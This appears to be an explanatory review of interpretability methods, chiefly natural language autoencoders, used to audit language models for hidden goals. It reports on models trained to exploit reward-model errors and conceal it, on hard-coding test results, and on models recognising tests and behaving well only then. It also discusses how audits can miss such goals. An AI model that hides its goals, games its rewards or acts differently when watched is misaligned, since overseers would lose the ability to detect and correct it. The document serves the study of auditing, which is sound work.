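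The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That conclusion is reasonable, but a more suspicious auditor could have read the same words as evidence of dishonesty.

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the input, such as quotations that don't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are true more often than claims about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several positions. They therefore look for recurring themes and are wary of claims that appear only once. But they could check only claims about the text, and nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning are wrong as often, or whether repetition makes those more reliable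 too. A claim about deception, for example, could also recur because the verbalizer tends to mention deception whatever the input.

### A high score with false descriptions

In August 2026, other researchers tested how much the warm start matters, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one NLA normally. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false. A language model then judged whether each claim in the finished descriptions was true of the text.

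| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were untrue of the text. The researchers call such claims "implausible", whether or not a reader would find them convincing. They avoid "false" because they don't know what the model was computing.

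A false description can still be informative if its errors follow a regular pattern. For example, if the verbalizer writes "cats" whenever the text is about dogs and "trains" whenever it is about ships, the reconstructor can learn to translate, and the score can be excellent even though every description is wrong. A few true words might also account for most of the score. Even when Claude was told to lie, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final passage of each normal description scored 0.67.

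Training does remove material that doesn't help at all. When the researchers added a call to destroy Carthage to every warm-start description, the verbalizer stopped producing it within 100 training steps.

The experiment shows that a good score doesn't guarantee true descriptions, but it is less clear how much a normal warm start protects against false ones. On this small model, 92% of even the normal NLA's claims were untrue. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better, although its score was lower, at 0.61: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true of the text. A false warm start on a model of that size would be a more informative test.

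### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect score, because a description only has to identify a pattern of activity for the reconstructor to rebuild it. For example, a description might link a pattern to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If those words are enough to identify the pattern, replacing the claim about what it does with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not lower the score.

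They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas seemed to be an intermediate step towards the answer. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap probably wouldn't have changed the answer in this way.

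The paper is right that the score can't certify an explanation, but its conclusion overstates this by calling the score "completely insensitive" to claims about what a pattern does. As the paper acknowledges earlier, such a claim can affect the score if it changes the reconstruction. The score improves when the claim brings the reconstruction closer to the original, which true claims may do more often than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy and they tested only claims about the text.

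Interventions partly answer the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activity. When they made the change strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

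This shows that the edited description contains information that can change the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned the original rhyme, since inserting the idea of a mouse into any model might make it write "mouse".

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number but gave it instructions with a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and altered the model's activity to match. The model gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change had less effect. The edit didn't contain the answer, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely.

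Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded as if its instructions had mentioned a penalty. The activity clearly influenced the choice, but it could represent the instructions themselves, a belief about them or a leaning towards certain answers. The difference matters in an audit, though not for many other purposes, because a model that has merely read about a reward is less worrying than one that pursues rewards in general. The result also depended on the size of the reward and on technical settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

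### Does the model know it is being tested?

Auditors worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it might also suspect one without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

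Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by reading the activity at 50 random positions in each response and counting the response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at 0.3% of positions, about 14% of responses would be counted as aware, and with 200 positions the figure would be 45%. The low rate for real conversations shows that errors are less common than this there, but they might be more common in text that looks like an exam.

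Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and they pushed the model's activity towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure generally moved as expected, although several of the changes from rewriting prompts were small enough to be noise.

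So the NLA probably detects something that differs between tests and real use, but this may not be a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. A model trained on thousands of exam questions can recognise another one without concluding that it is being tested.

One of the results also shows that an NLA can miss the model's awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The rate of awareness measured with the NLA was lower than the rate of these written statements. The measure used random positions, which could easily miss a short remark, but the researchers also found no sign of awareness in the descriptions of words right next to such remarks. The absence of any mention of a test in an NLA's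 output is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't recognised one.

### Auditing games with planted goals

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a goal in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

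Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this task to an AI agent. The agent found the goal 12–15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found an NLA description that linked this to known errors in reward models. The documents weren't in the NLA's own training data, so the information must have come from the model.

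The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors there. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but not the reward model. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have such a finding to guide them and might well choose the wrong layer.

A 12% success rate would also be hard to use in practice. If ten agents investigated independently, at least one would find the goal 72% of the time. But on average about nine of the ten reports would miss it, and some of those might propose a different goal. In the game, a grader who knows the answer picks out the correct report, but an auditor of a real model would have to test every proposal.

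### More models and more kinds of training

AuditBench tests auditing methods on a wider range of cases. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours using either documents that described them or example conversations that showed them. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to them.

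An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The table shows its success rate with some of the extra tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Many replies with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
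| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts and return the audited model's answers, without using its internal activity. For instance, some models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. When the agent had such a model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. None of the tools that use internal activity helped the agent investigate this behaviour.

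Those tools did help on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. AuditBench included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activity), but not NLAs.

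Pushing a model towards "honesty" often made it confess to faults it didn't have. These false confessions are highly plausible to an auditor, and the auditing agent wasted time following them up.

Accurate evidence didn't always help either. In models that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

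All of these behaviours came from brief extra training for a single purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training can leave unusually clear traces, so goals that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same kinds of tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. The paper's system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to real prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on NLAs.

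In one case, a short program contained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplied a random fraction by its first input, rounded down and added the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B usually described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one response in 30 contained the error, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

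These experiments provide the correct answers for a test of explanations, a form of counterfactual prediction. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicts whether a particular edit will change the behaviour. It does this first from the original conversation alone, as a baseline, and then also using an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the three tools had a statistically significant effect on the AUC of 1,294 predictions about Gemma. The changes ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings. The results were similar for another target model and when other companies' models made the predictions.

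The tools' output changed some predictions, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who read about parameter names and number ranges in the same description would have to guess whether one had affected the other.

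Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in auditing games because a planted goal produces something out of place in the model's activity, such as a reference to reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

The result leaves open whether the tools' descriptions are true. The test covered only behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain, and some of the edits may have had effects that no description could predict. The agent also couldn't alter the model's activity, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of their own findings. But researchers have less reason to trust a tool on causes they can't check if it can't help with the ones they can.

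NLAs can be defended as a source of hypotheses, which auditors then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether language models could suggest the same hypotheses without an NLA. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the unexpected Russian and the rigged calculator, to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes. In at least six of ten attempts for each behaviour, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among the model's first three guesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally hinted at them. Even so, an auditor should ask a language model for its guesses before treating an NLA's suggestion as a discovery.

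### Models' own explanations

A simpler approach is to ask the model why it gave an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that this can help. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is

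$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where each A is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation raises this share from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The explanations therefore gave information about which inputs matter, but they did not correct most of the predicting models' errors, and 5–15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models made the wrong prediction. In a moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

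A model's own explanation was more useful for prediction than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such an advantage differently and didn't find one. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Both results could be right, because a model's explanation may reveal more about its habits than an outsider's would, while an outsider that has studied enough of the model's behaviour may predict it equally well.

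This is encouraging for ordinary decisions, but the models in this study had no obvious reason to hide anything. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and an auditor can't assume that a model with a real hidden goal would be more open than they were.

### How much assurance this evidence gives

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It draws on four sources of evidence: earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the current models, and the results of their alignment assessment. Taken alone, two of these make such misalignment only "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely", according to the report.

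Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead both the current assessment and the assessments of earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models can do, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal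 version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

If the main reassurance is that the models aren't capable enough, it will weaken as the models improve. Explanations of their internals would then matter more, but present evidence suggests these explanations aren't ready for a larger role.

### Working rules for auditors

Before testing an explanation, auditors should write down what it predicts and what result would count against it. Otherwise, they can fit a vague description to almost any outcome. In the calculator case, the model's instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user. Telling the model that the user could see the output should make it more likely to mention the discrepancy if it was trying to deceive the user, but should make little difference if it simply trusted its own sum.

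Auditors also need to know how convincing a worthless explanation would be. They could test this, as with experts and heatmaps, by judging a mix of real and fake explanations without knowing which are which. The fakes could be descriptions of activity from unrelated conversations and the output of an NLA that had a false start. Auditors could also compare the NLA with a person or model that reads only the conversation. If the NLA does no better, it hasn't revealed anything about the model's internals that the auditor needed.

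An explanation of what a model's internal state does needs to be tested with an intervention, which should separate that explanation from the most likely alternative. For example, a model might behave differently in a test because it believes it is being tested or because it is reacting to artificial wording. Making the test more realistic doesn't separate these explanations, because it changes both the belief and the wording. An auditor could vary the two independently.

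| Prompt | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state reflects artificial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic wording, with good evidence that it is a test | Strong | Weak |
| Exam-like wording, with good evidence that a real user needs the answer | Weak | Strong |

The prompt would contain the evidence about the test, so an NLA might just repeat it. The auditor should also strengthen and weaken the state directly and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model believed it was in a test. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

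Auditors should also record every reading, including those that led nowhere. An NLA applied to 50 positions in each of 100 conversations produces 5,000 descriptions. If one in 1,000 sounds sinister by accident, the auditor will have about five alarming examples from a harmless model, and a report of only those five would be very persuasive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a good example by reporting that their edits to the rhyme often failed and that the experiment with even numbers didn't work on the public service.

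A clean result should be judged the same way, because its value depends on how often the method finds a hidden goal when there is one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before the audit, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 15% of planted goals, a clean result lowers that chance only to 8.6%. If it finds 58%, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. The real reductions are probably smaller, since a goal that nobody planted may be harder to find.
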